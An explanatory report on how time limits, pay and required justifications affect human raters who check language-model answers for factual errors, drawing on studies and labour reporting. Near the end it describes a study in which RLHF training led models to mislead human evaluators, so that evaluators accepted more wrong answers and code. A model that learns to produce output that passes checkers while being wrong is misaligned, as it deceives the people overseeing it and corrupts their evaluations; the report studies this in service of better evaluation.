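# Time budgets and effort incentives for human raters checking model factuality

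## What a rater does to check an answer, and how misses are counted

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer factual questions fluently but sometimes incorrectly. Developers want to know how often they are wrong, but the models produce far more answers than people could check. So developers use an automatic judge, a program (usually another language model) that labels an answer, or the individual statements in it, as correct or incorrect. Someone has to test the judge before anyone relies on it. Usually, a research team pays raters to decide whether each answer in a sample is factually correct, treats their labels as the truth, then runs the judge on the same sample and counts how often its labels match the raters'. A sample with these human labels is called a gold-label set.

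Scoring a judge against human labels cannot separate a rater's mistake from the judge's. If a rater overlooks a wrong date, a judge that flags it loses a point and a judge that also overlooks it gains one. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, pooled 1,749 statements from 14 benchmarks in which the task is to decide whether a supplied document supports a statement. They inspected by hand 344 cases where a model had contradicted the human label and other models found its reasoning sound. The label was wrong in 117 of these, the model was wrong in 68, and the rest were ambiguous. After the team cleaned the set, one checker fell from second place to fifth. The inspected cases were the most likely to have wrong labels. Across the whole collection, 6.7% of labels were wrong, which is still enough to matter when judges score within a few points of each other.

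Some of these mistakes come from ambiguity or lack of knowledge. Others come from haste, which the buyer of the labels can partly control.

### The steps of a check

A careful rater reads the answer, picks out the claims, decides which ones to look up, searches for a source, compares the source with the claim, chooses a label and records it. A claim is a single statement that a person can check on its own. "Tokyo, which became the capital in 1869, is Japan's largest city" contains two claims, one about when Tokyo became the capital and one about its size.

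*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) documents this work in unusual detail. The study collected 170 answers from eleven models to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Software split the answers into claims, 11.3 per answer on average, and gathered up to ten web pages for each claim from a list of vetted sites. Three professional raters read the question and the full answer, went through the pages in order and stopped as soon as they could decide. They then recorded a label, the link and the passage that decided it. About one in five of the claims they could settle was wrong. Each check took about three minutes and cost about $2.50, so one rater would need more than half an hour per answer. A rater given only the answer would also have to pick out the claims and search for sources, which adds work and more chances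 to cut corners.

A rater who skims the answer saves a little time but misses small words that can make a claim false, such as "only" or "until 2019". Treating a whole sentence as one claim saves more time, but the rater may then confirm that Tokyo is the largest city and pass the sentence without checking the year it also gives.

Raters save the most time by choosing which claims to look up. Suppose an answer has eleven claims, and each takes three minutes to look up or ten seconds to judge from memory. A rater who looks up every claim needs 33 minutes, while one who looks up three and judges the rest from memory needs about ten. Raters will mostly skip the claims that sound right, so the errors they miss will be plausible ones, such as a number close to the true one. Later steps in the check can't catch these errors, because the rater never opens a source for the skipped claims.

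A hurried rater runs one search, glances at the top results and accepts the claim if nothing there contradicts it. Haste can also lead raters to mark correct claims as wrong. In *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025), crowd workers (people who take small paid tasks online) checked short AI-written hotel summaries against the hotels' descriptions. In-house experts reviewed 60 of the passages that workers had marked as errors and found no error in 32 of them. The researchers suspect that workers who could not quickly find a fact in a long description marked it as wrong, even though the instructions recommended using the browser's text search.

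Raters can also take a shortcut when comparing a claim with a page, by checking only that the page is about the right subject. This lets through claims that distort a real source, such as one that cites a real study for the opposite of what it found. Deciding on a label is relatively quick, but the label may not show how much the rater read. Niwa and colleagues instructed raters to accept a claim that something has *not* been announced if none of the candidate pages mentioned an announcement. A rater who opened only two pages could therefore enter the same label as one who read all ten.

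Failing to record when raters consult sources doesn't itself cause misses, but it hides the other shortcuts. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) acknowledges that its human labels contain errors and that it has no log of how often raters consulted outside sources. Without such a log, readers can't tell which labels were checked against a source and which were made from memory.

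### Errors that read well

If raters don't check claims that sound right, they should miss more errors in well-written answers. Wu and Aji (2023) tested something close to this in *Style Over Substance*. They had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, answer 40 general-knowledge questions in twelve versions. Some versions were correct, some contained seeded errors (errors that researchers plant to see whether raters catch them), and some had sound facts but bad spelling or grammar. Each came in a long form of about 100 words and a short form of about 50. 377 crowd workers and 20 experts, all with at least a master's degree, saw the answers in pairs and picked the better one or declared a tie. The interface made crowd workers wait at least 20 seconds before submitting.

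Wu and Aji converted the choices into ratings using the Elo system from chess. Two answers with equal ratings should split their contests evenly, while an answer rated 100 points higher than another should score about 64%, with a win counting as one and a tie as half.

| Version of the answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error, long | 1074 | 1137 |
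| Several major factual errors, long | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct facts, grammar mistakes, long | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 |

Crowd workers rated answers with several major errors above short correct answers, and about level with answers whose only fault was grammar. The long correct version rated only 66 points above the answer with several major errors, which implies that the wrong answer would still take about 41% of the points when the two were compared. Experts marked major errors down heavily, but they also rated an answer with one minor error above a short correct one.

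Some of these errors were obvious, such as an answer that recommended ten cups of coffee a day as a remedy for stress. Raters could catch that without a search engine, so at least some of the misses came from how they read the answers or how much weight they gave to facts.

One fair objection is that the raters were choosing the better answer overall, so they may have noticed the errors and preferred the longer text anyway. But when Wu and Aji asked about accuracy separately, the crowd workers rated short answers with several major errors almost the same as short correct answers (955 and 963). It is harder to say how much of the experts' advantage came from time, because they spent about two minutes on each pair but also differed from the crowd in education.

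The finding is now three years old, and the nearest recent evidence is mixed. Most of it comes from platforms where users vote between two model answers, rather than from paid checking. In *Search Arena* (2025), which covers models that search the web, users tended to prefer answers with more citations, and the association was almost as strong for irrelevant citations (a coefficient of 0.27) as for citations that supported the answer's claims (0.29). This pattern would appear if voters noticed links without opening them. In *SciArena* (2025), however, users asking about scientific literature preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. Human judges in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) also marked down answers whose inline citations did not match the reference list, but a reader can spot that mismatch without opening any sources.

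*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), a mainly qualitative study, followed evaluators through three rounds of judging model answers. As the tasks grew denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues, and wrong but well-formed answers passed as credible. By contrast, *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) surveyed 115 lay people about chatbot replies to common health problems and found that a confident or tentative tone made little difference. Accuracy mattered a good deal more, although 11% to 36% of participants, depending on the reply, still called an inaccurate reply accurate. The survey was small, and the researchers judged the replies' accuracy themselves, without a clinician. Still, it suggests that style is not the only influence on people's judgments, and that they can respond to accuracy when the question is familiar.

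### Counting what a rater finds

To count the errors a rater misses, someone has to know in advance whether each claim is correct. Votes between answers don't provide that count. Suppose an answer contains 20 claims and 4 are wrong. The rater finds 2 of the wrong claims, misses the other 2, and marks 1 correct claim as an error.

| | Rater marks an error | Rater accepts the claim | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
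| Wrong claims | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Correct claims | 1 | 15 | 16 |
| Total | 3 | 17 | 20 |

Rater recall is the share of real errors that the rater finds, here 2 of 4, or 50%. Precision is the share of the rater's marks that point to real errors, here 2 of 3, or 67%. The one correct claim marked as an error is a false alarm, so the false-alarm rate is 1 of the 16 correct claims, or about 6%. Recall and precision can move in opposite directions, because a rater who marks every doubtful claim will find more errors but also raise more false alarms.

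Planting errors in real text lets researchers measure recall, the share of those errors that raters catch. Fan and Chang (2026), in *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, gave 639 undergraduates an AI-generated report of about 1,200 words with 12 planted faults, including fabricated citations and conclusions that contradicted the data. The students worked under a time limit and gave a reason for each problem they marked. A catch counted only if the reason identified the planted fault, so a lucky mark on the right sentence did not raise recall. In *DeepFact* (2026), researchers used the same method with experts, hiding claims with known answers in their batches, and found that the experts' unassisted checking was unreliable.

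Accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is a poor substitute. The rater in the table got 17 of 20 claims right, or 85%. A rater who accepts every claim without reading gets 16 right, or 80%, with a recall of zero. If only 1 claim in 20 were wrong, that rater would reach 95%. Real data can be similarly skewed. In SummEval, a collection of human ratings of machine-written summaries, 89% of the scores for factual consistency are the top mark, according to *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). A rater who always gave the top mark would match that 89%.

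Agreement between raters has the same problem. Suppose two raters each find two of the four errors, with no overlap and no false alarms. They give the same label to 16 of the 20 claims, an agreement of 80%, even though they found none of the same errors. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Each rater marks 10% of claims as errors, so chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11, slightly worse than chance. But kappa can't detect errors that both raters miss. If both mark only the same two errors, kappa is a perfect 1, while each rater's recall is 50%.

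It is safer to report results for each label separately, because a single agreement figure can hide a low rate on one label. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two annotators judged a sample of 300 claims without seeing the automatic labels. When they agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of one automatic method's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones.

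Teams that want a single number often use macro F1, as Seo and colleagues did. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for one label. Macro F1 averages the F1 for "wrong" with the F1 for "correct", giving both equal weight however rare errors are. The rater in the table scores 0.74 and the idle rater 0.44, a much wider gap than between their accuracies of 85% and 80%.

Some projects have raters highlight faulty passages instead of labelling a fixed list of claims. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, adapt precision and recall to this task by giving partial credit when a highlighted passage overlaps only part of the reference passage. Texts without errors have nothing to recall, so they get a separate score, which is 1 if the rater marks nothing, 1/2 after one mark and 1/3 after two. The researchers also reviewed 108 marks by crowd workers who had passed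 a qualification test and were checking short texts against their source data. Only 45% of the marks were fully correct. Another 17 marks flagged a real problem but put it in the wrong category, and 31 were incorrect.

### What a buyer of labels can change

A team that wants better labels can look for better raters, or it can change how much time its current raters get, how it pays them and what they must write down.

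The time budget is the number of minutes the buyer allows, or pays for, on one answer. A larger budget lets a rater look up eleven claims instead of three, but does not oblige the rater to do so.

Pay affects whether a rater wants to do the full check. A piece rate pays a fixed amount per finished item, regardless of quality, so a rater who cuts a 33-minute check to ten minutes more than triples their hourly earnings. An accuracy bonus, extra pay that depends on how correct the labels are, is meant to offset that temptation. Schmidtová and colleagues paid £8 an hour, plus £4.60 an hour for workers who passed two attention checks, which were items with a known, obvious error. Only 24% passed. The bonus was clearly not enough, but because every worker had the same offer, the result can't show whether it helped.

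A justification is a written reason, quotation or source that the rater must give for a label. Niwa and colleagues, for example, required a link and a passage, which make it harder for raters to label from memory undetected. Justifications also take time to write. Kasner and colleagues did not ask their crowd workers for reasons and thought that doing so would have slowed the workers down. Even without giving reasons, the workers took 129 seconds per text.

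## Time limits and pay in commercial rating work

Niwa and colleagues' raters took about three minutes per claim, with the web pages already gathered for them. Some people who rate chatbot answers for a living have had five minutes or less for a whole task. Most of the evidence about their conditions comes from journalists, leaked documents and a union survey. These accounts describe the raters' time limits and pay, but nobody in them measured how accurate the raters' labels were.

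### Google's raters

In 2023, raters of Bard, the Google chatbot later renamed Gemini, had as little as three minutes for some answers. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, which drew on a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Google's guidelines let them grade some answers from "your current knowledge or quick web search" without "a rigorous fact check". One training example was Bard's dosage advice for lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. Raters who judged from memory or stopped after a quick search were therefore sometimes following the guidelines, even if they seemed to be taking shortcuts.

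Later accounts mostly concern GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reported that it employed about 1,400 raters under a contract with Google in May 2025. That September, the Guardian reported that a timer there for reading, fact-checking and rating about 500 words had been cut from 30 minutes to 15. Other tasks had a limit of 10 minutes. According to *It Turns Out That Google’s AI Is Being Trained by an Army*, Tangermann's summary of the Guardian article, the raters earned $16 to $21 an hour and checked answers on subjects as specialised as astrophysics. One rater described pressure to work faster while handling answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer.

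Google replied that raters "help us measure how well our systems are working" and do not directly affect its models. This may answer the criticism that underpaid workers make the chatbot sound smart, but it is less reassuring about Google's evaluations, which depend on accurate labels.

Wired also reported five-minute timers that month and found two pay tiers among GlobalLogic's "super raters", many of whom have advanced degrees. Those hired directly earned $28 to $32 an hour and those hired through subcontractors earned $18 to $22, according to HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025). Fraizer had separately found that subcontracted workers made about two-thirds of their colleagues' wages, which fits Wired's figures. Google said GlobalLogic and its subcontractors, as the employers, were responsible for pay and conditions. GlobalLogic declined to comment to either publication.

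### Seconds per claim

The time available to check each claim in a 15-minute task depends on how many claims the 500-word answer contains. No published count exists for these tasks, so the table below assumes 10, 20 or 30 claims. It also allows two minutes for reading the answer, at 250 words a minute, and no time for writing comments.

| Timer | 10 claims | 20 claims | 30 claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
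| 30 minutes | 168 seconds each | 84 seconds each | 56 seconds each |
| 15 minutes | 78 seconds each | 39 seconds each | 26 seconds each |
| 5 minutes | 18 seconds each | 9 seconds each | 6 seconds each |

With 20 claims, or one for every 25 words, the 15-minute timer leaves 39 seconds for each. At Niwa and colleagues' pace of three minutes per claim, the rater could fully check four claims and would have to judge the other 16 from memory. If the rater picked the four at random, they would on average open a source for one error in five. The old 30-minute timer allowed nine full checks.

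This is somewhat pessimistic, because one web page can settle several claims and a rater who knows the subject can safely pass some of them without a search. The five-minute row may also be too pessimistic, because tasks with that limit may involve shorter answers.

### What raters reported about time and quality

The broadest evidence on time pressure comes from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the advocacy group TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), which is part of the Communications Workers of America. Between April and July 2025, the two groups surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them.

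TechEquity and AWU-CWA, which ran the *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, both campaign for better conditions in this industry. They told respondents on the questionnaire that the results would support organisations trying to "build worker power". They recruited through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints were probably more likely to respond. The respondents also included search raters, content moderators and writers, so the percentages don't describe fact-checkers alone.

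Of those surveyed, 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task. More than half of this group felt the time was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% at least occasionally skipped or escalated a task for this reason, and 33% did so every week.

Skipping partly protects label quality, because the hardest answers go to someone else. But Google narrowed that option in late 2024. Android Authority reports that its instructions had told raters to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise" in the subject, such as coding or mathematics. Google then began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity. An unfamiliar subject usually takes longer to check, so the change would have added to the time pressure unless the timers were lengthened too.

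Raters were often unsure how their employers judged quality. Only 14% of respondents found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear, while 50% called them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. One GlobalLogic worker described a 97% accuracy target and instructions that did not cover the range of answers workers had to rate. Where errors are rare enough, a rater could meet that target by accepting every claim.

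The interviews better illustrate how a time limit changes the work. A woman who checked facts for Google projects through Digitive, a GlobalLogic subcontractor, had five minutes per task and said her employer monitored the time closely. Andrew Lauzon, a union member and former super rater at GlobalLogic, said raters who didn't know something were told to ask Gemini instead of spending an hour researching it themselves.

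If Lauzon's account is right, copying Gemini's answers is a particular problem for gold labels. A rater who copies an answer also copies its mistakes, and an automatic judge built on Gemini would get credit for making the same mistakes. Errors from ordinary haste would not favour one judge so directly.

### How each contract rewards speed

Raters on a piece rate earn more per hour the faster they work. The platform Mindrift uses a version of this, paying for each accurately completed task, according to 2025 reporting from the Pulitzer Center. The accuracy condition should discourage careless work, but only to the extent that the platform's reviewers can spot it. A rater who misses a plausible error still gets paid if the reviewers miss it too.

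Hourly pay protects careful raters by paying them the same per hour as hasty ones, but a time limit on each task can remove that protection. A worker at Telus, another supplier of raters, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that raters who spent ten minutes on a five-minute task were paid for five. On some projects at Outlier, a platform for AI training work, a task expired at its time limit and the worker received no pay for it.

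Suppose the piece rate is $4 per answer, the hourly wage is $16 and the timer allows 15 minutes per answer. A rater who takes exactly 15 minutes per answer earns $16 an hour under every arrangement, but the effect of working faster or slower depends on the contract.

| Minutes spent on the answer | Piece rate | Hourly, no limit | Hourly, paid up to the limit | Hourly, task expires at the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
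| 10 | $24.00 an hour | $16.00 | $16.00 | $16.00 |
| 15 | $16.00 | $16.00 | $16.00 | $16.00 |
| 20 | $12.00 | $16.00 | $12.00 | $0 |
| 33 | $7.27 | $16.00 | $7.27 | $0 |

Past the time limit, capped hourly pay works like a piece rate because extra time is unpaid. A rater who spends 33 minutes looking up eleven claims earns less than half the stated wage under either system. Below the limit they differ, because capped hourly pay gives raters no reason to finish in 10 minutes instead of 15. Letting tasks expire is harsher than either, and could push raters to submit whatever they have as the deadline approaches.

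Employers can also punish slowness by firing raters. One Digitive worker recalled a manager of Google's rating projects warning, "You better get your times down or you won’t have a job". Another did not know whether they ranked in the middle or at the top. A rater in that position has a reason to work faster than the official limit requires, even when paid by the hour. If the employer then bases new limits on workers' recorded times, each time raters speed up, the next limit will be shorter.

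Some raters also have a reason not to work too fast. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that reviewers on OpenAI projects treat very fast work as one sign that a contractor has used AI, which can lead to dismissal. But a rater can take a believable amount of time and still open very few sources.

### Advertised and earned pay in late 2026

The most detailed recent account of this work, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), uses leaked documents to describe an OpenAI project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of responses. OpenAI replied that it filters out personal information before contractors see a conversation, though the filter can miss some.

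Reviewers on OpenAI's Project Lily earned more than $50 an hour, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026). One reviewer called the work "very rote" and said that the rules kept changing and often conflicted. Reviewers flag obvious factual mistakes but do not otherwise grade accuracy, so the project shows how a large rating project runs but is only a loose guide to fact-checking. The gap between its pay and GlobalLogic's isn't evidence that wages have risen since 2025, because the companies and tasks differ.

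Advertised rates vary widely. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, covers 3,988 open roles that stated an hourly rate on 4 December 2026. For work in English, platforms' median rates ranged from $12 at OpenTrain AI to $160 at Alignerr. Some of that spread comes from differences in the work and in where platforms hire. But even for the same broad kind of work, among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. In law, medicine and finance, the best-paying platform advertised $300 and the worst-paying $24.

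A rater's effective hourly pay also depends on unpaid hours. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's respondents reported a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week. About two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for this time. A worker with the median wage and hours would earn $435 a week. Three unpaid hours of waiting would cut that worker's effective rate to $13.59 an hour, and eight would cut it to $11.76.

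Workers at Outlier in five countries told the research group AlgorithmWatch that most of their time in training and meetings was unpaid (*The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*). A language specialist in Portugal estimated that the pay was below the minimum wage once those hours were counted.

Well-paid work can also stop without notice. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on a Chinese news site, describes a former content marketer called Katya (a pseudonym), who answered an advertisement for writing work from $45 an hour that led her to Mercor, a company that supplies contractors to AI developers. Her first project there was paused after two days, and Mercor then cancelled it. When the company offered her a job evaluating chatbot conversations, the introductory call was to start in 45 minutes, on a Sunday evening. Having just lost one project, she accepted and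 worked until she had to sleep.

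## How detection changes with the time allowed

GlobalLogic reportedly cut one of its timers from 30 minutes to 15, which gave raters half as long to look things up. The drop in errors found depends on how quickly raters find them and how many more they would have found in the second 15 minutes, so it is not necessarily half.

### A simple model of the search

Let R(t) be rater recall after t minutes on one answer. Some errors lie beyond a given rater's knowledge or sources, so let C be the share of errors that this rater could ever find. Now suppose that in any minute the rater has the same chance of coming across each findable error that is still undiscovered. Recall then grows in proportion to what remains:

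dR/dt = (C − R)/τ

Here τ (the Greek letter tau) is a number of minutes that sets the rater's pace, and a smaller τ means a faster rater. Because recall starts at zero, the solution is

R(t) = C(1 − e^(−t/τ))

After τ minutes the rater has found 63% of the findable errors, and after 2τ minutes 86%. The marginal gain, which is the recall that a little more time adds, is the slope of this curve:

dR/dt = (C/τ)e^(−t/τ)

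The slope starts at C/τ and halves every 0.69τ minutes, so each extra minute buys less than the one before.

The table gives an example with C = 0.8 and τ = 8 minutes. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from any experiment. The last two columns keep the ceiling at 0.8 but change how the rater reaches it.

| Minutes | Recall, τ = 8 | Gain per extra minute, τ = 8 | Recall, half the findable errors easy and half hard | Recall, claims checked in order |
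| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.054 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.029 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| 15 | 0.68 | 0.015 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| 30 | 0.78 | 0.002 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

For a rater with a single pace, going from 5 minutes to 10 adds 20 percentage points of recall, while going from 15 to 30 adds only 10. After half an hour, this rater will find almost nothing more.

Real errors differ in difficulty, though. In the fourth column, half the findable errors have a τ of 3 minutes and the other half a τ of 20 minutes. The rater finds the easy ones quickly and then slows down. After 30 minutes, the rater could still gain 9 points, compared with 2 in the single-pace case. A team that fitted one τ to results from short time limits would therefore underestimate what a long limit could add.

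The last column describes a methodical rater who looks up eleven claims one after another, at three minutes each. If the wrong claims could be anywhere in the answer, this rater finds errors at a steady rate until the claims run out, so halving the timer from 30 minutes to 15 halves recall, from 0.73 to 0.36. In the other columns, raters find more errors early because they can tell which claims look suspicious and check those first, which they can't do when the errors are plausible.

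### Reading comprehension with 60 to 120 seconds

The experiments that varied the time limit used seconds rather than minutes, and none of them asked people to find every error in a text. The task closest to checking an answer comes from *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Online workers chose between two answers to a question about a long passage, usually a science-fiction story of about 5,000 words. They had only the passage in one condition, the passage and short quotations from it in another, and the quotations plus a written argument for each answer in a third.

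Parrish and colleagues varied the time limit in a pilot with three rounds. Workers had 60 seconds per question in the first round. After some complained that they couldn't read the arguments in time, the researchers allowed 90 seconds for half the questions in the second round and 120 seconds for half in the third. Accuracy rose only slightly with more time, and the gain was largest when workers had only the passage. Even this may overstate the effect, because the researchers also report "virtually no difference" between 60 and 120 seconds and slightly lower accuracy at 120 than at 90.

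Practice could account for some of the small gain, because the longer limits came in later rounds of the pilot, when workers had more experience. In the main study, which kept the limit at 90 seconds, workers became about 4 points more accurate between their first ten tasks and their last ten.

This result may not count against the search model, in which the first minutes are the most productive, because raising a time limit adds working time only for people whom the old limit would have stopped. In the main study, the median worker finished in 69 seconds with the passage alone and in under a minute in the other two conditions, so most left part of their 90 seconds unused. Workers earned $0.15 per question plus $0.40 for a correct answer, which rewarded accuracy but also gave them a reason to move on.

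The length of the passages also matters. At 250 words a minute, a 5,000-word story takes 20 minutes to read, so workers could read only about a tenth of it within even the longest limit. They could search for a keyword and read around it, but if that didn't quickly turn up the answer, the next useful step was to read the story properly, and none of the three limits left time for that.

### Why a time limit improved relevance labels

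Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) reported in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* that time limits improved the quality of labels. Their crowd workers judged how relevant a document was to a search topic, a routine task in testing search engines. The best labels came with 25 to 30 seconds per document.

Maddalena's doctoral thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, describes the four experiments behind that result. All four measured quality by agreement with expert labels, using Cohen's kappa. In the first, workers in the United States and India had no time limit. The median judgment took about 13 seconds, and roughly three-quarters took less than 27 seconds.

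The second experiment set limits of 30, 15, 7 and 3 seconds, after which the document disappeared. Among American workers, kappa was 0.43 at 30 seconds, 0.52 at 15, 0.51 at 7 and 0.39 at 3. The lower kappa at 30 seconds is hard to interpret because every worker was given the limits in that order and was still learning the task during the 30-second documents.

To remove this problem, the third experiment gave each worker the same limit throughout and reused the documents from the first.

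| Workers | No limit | 30-second limit | 15-second limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| India | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

The limit made almost no difference on this measure. Maddalena reports a gain at 15 seconds on a second set of expert labels, but the larger improvement came in the fourth experiment, which changed the rule as well as the time. Each document stayed on the screen for a fixed period, from 6 to 50 seconds, and workers could not move on early. Kappa for American workers reached 0.61 at 30 seconds, compared to 0.50 without a limit.

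Requiring workers to spend 30 seconds sets a minimum time as well as a maximum. About three-quarters of workers would have finished sooner if left to themselves, so the rule made them look for longer. The labels may have improved because the rule slowed down the faster workers, cut off the slower ones, or both. The experiment can't separate these effects. For buyers of factuality labels, the result seems to support setting a minimum time at least as much as setting a maximum.

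The thesis suggests a different explanation for the benefit: generous time allows distraction and attracts lazy workers, and people who take more than 30 seconds may be doing something else at the same time. This is plausible for a task that most people finish in 13 seconds, but Maddalena did not measure attention. The explanation also applies less well to a rater who can use the extra minutes to look up eleven claims.

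The peak at 25 to 30 seconds is fairly broad. The fourth experiment held the total paid time per document at 150 seconds, using, for example, 25 workers at 6 seconds, five at 30 or three at 50, and combined their labels by majority vote. Kappa for the American workers was 0.60 at 21.5 seconds, 0.54 at 25, 0.61 at 30 and 0.54 at 37.5, which looks like noise around a plateau. When Maddalena compared the display times using three workers for each, quality rose until about 30 seconds and then levelled off.

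Agreement was lowest on the topics of ultraviolet damage to the eyes and carbon monoxide poisoning, so Maddalena suggested that short time limits suit general subjects better than technical ones. Many answers that commercial raters check are technical.

### The same accuracy, but different mistakes

Online workers may be distracted or doing two jobs at once, so a similar laboratory experiment is useful. *The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior* (Rahbariasl, 2018) describes one at the University of Waterloo, in which 48 participants, nearly all of them students, each judged the relevance of 120 documents, half of which were relevant. Participants had 15, 30 or 60 seconds per document and saw either the full text or a paragraph-long excerpt selected by software. When the time ran out, the document disappeared, but they could still answer.

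| | 15-second limit | 30-second limit | 60-second limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average time used | 9.0 seconds | 12.3 seconds | 17.0 seconds |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | 72% |
| Relevant documents marked relevant | 68% | 64% | 64% |
| Irrelevant documents marked relevant | 30% | 26% | 23% |

Participants with more time accepted clearly fewer irrelevant documents, a highly significant difference. They also seem to have missed slightly more relevant ones, although this could be chance. These two changes partly cancelled out, so accuracy rose only slightly, and the rise was not statistically significant. Someone looking only at accuracy could therefore conclude that 15 seconds is enough and overlook the drop in false alarms. A team testing time limits for fact-checking could make the same mistake if it recorded only the share of correct labels, and not recall and false alarms separately.

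Participants spent less than twice as long under the 60-second limit as under the 15-second limit. With full documents, they overran the 60-second limit in only 39 of 960 judgments and the 15-second limit in 204 of 960. As in the reading-comprehension study, participants left most of the longer limit unused, so the experiment mostly compared 9 seconds of work with 17.

Rahbariasl and Mark Smucker, the thesis supervisor, reported the same design with 60 participants in *Time-Limits and Summaries for Faster Relevance Assessing* (2019). A 15-second limit again sped up the work without significantly affecting quality, and so did replacing the full document with a summary. Participants liked summaries with a 60-second limit best. In the thesis, excerpts cut the average time from 14.9 to 10.6 seconds with no loss of accuracy. Excerpts work well here because a single paragraph can show that a document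 is relevant, but a rater checking eleven claims would need the right paragraph for each.

### Model output under a single limit

Two studies put people under time pressure while they checked text from language models, but neither varied the limit.

Krishna, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *GENAUDIT*, gave four people three minutes to find the errors in a short AI-written summary by comparing it with the original news article. The four were the best of 23 candidates in a qualifying test. The researchers knew where most of the errors were because they had used a model to insert extra ones. Working without software help on 48 summaries, the participants found 62.2% of the errors. The researchers set a fixed limit because they expected time to matter a great deal and thought performance might keep improving indefinitely with more of it.

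Their result is equally consistent with that expectation and its opposite. If the participants could eventually find every error (C = 1), recall of 62.2% after three minutes implies a τ of about 3.1 minutes, and six minutes would bring recall to 86%. If they could only ever find 65% of the errors, τ is just under one minute. They would then have found nearly all they could by three minutes, and doubling the time would raise recall only from 62% to 65%.

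Measuring recall at a second time limit, twice as long as the first, would separate these two cases. In the search model, the ratio R(2t)/R(t) equals 1 + e^(−t/τ), so two measurements are enough to work out τ and then C. For example, if recall at six minutes were 75%, the ratio would be 1.21, τ would be about 1.9 minutes and C would be about 0.78. A third time limit would test whether the model's curve has the right shape.

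Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used harder material in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Evaluators had three minutes to judge whether a model's answer to a question about a long passage was correct, or ten minutes to judge whether a program it wrote was correct. The 35 people who judged answers were native English speakers with experience of this kind of reading. The ten who judged programs were engineering and computer science students, and could run the code and write their own tests.

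The researchers compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs approved by people or by a reward model, an automatic substitute for their judgment. They trained two versions of the question-answering model, one using a reward model that had learned from people's verdicts on this task and the other using a reward model that had learned from general preferences between chatbot answers.

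| Task and limit | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passage questions, task-specific training, 3 minutes | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Passage questions, general training, 3 minutes | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Programs, 10 minutes | 31.3%, then 45.7% | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

Each question had only two possible answers, so random guessing would have been wrong half the time. After training, evaluators of the task-specific model did worse than that, rejecting only 35% of its wrong answers.

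Wen and colleagues report that evaluators used all three minutes on the passage questions, so the limit probably cut some of them short, and a fourth or fifth minute might have helped. The passages ran to about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), too long for anyone to read closely in that time. People working without a time limit had produced the reference answers that the study treated as correct.

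On the programs, evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's output (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, yet made more mistakes because the output was harder to check. In the search model, the training could have raised τ, so that evaluators needed longer to find the errors, or lowered C, so that they could no longer find some errors however long they looked. More time would fix only the first problem, and results from a single time limit can't show which one occurred. The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters each, and errors by today's much stronger models may be harder to find.

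Comparing studies doesn't show how extra time affects detection, because the studies differ in other ways. Parrish and colleagues gave workers 90 seconds and only the passage, and the workers were right on about 62% to 70% of questions, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong option. Wen and colleagues drew on the same collection of passages and gave evaluators twice as long, but the evaluators were right on only 57% to 59% of questions, even before RLHF. Those evaluators also had to read a model's argument for one of the answers, and the two studies used different people and different questions.

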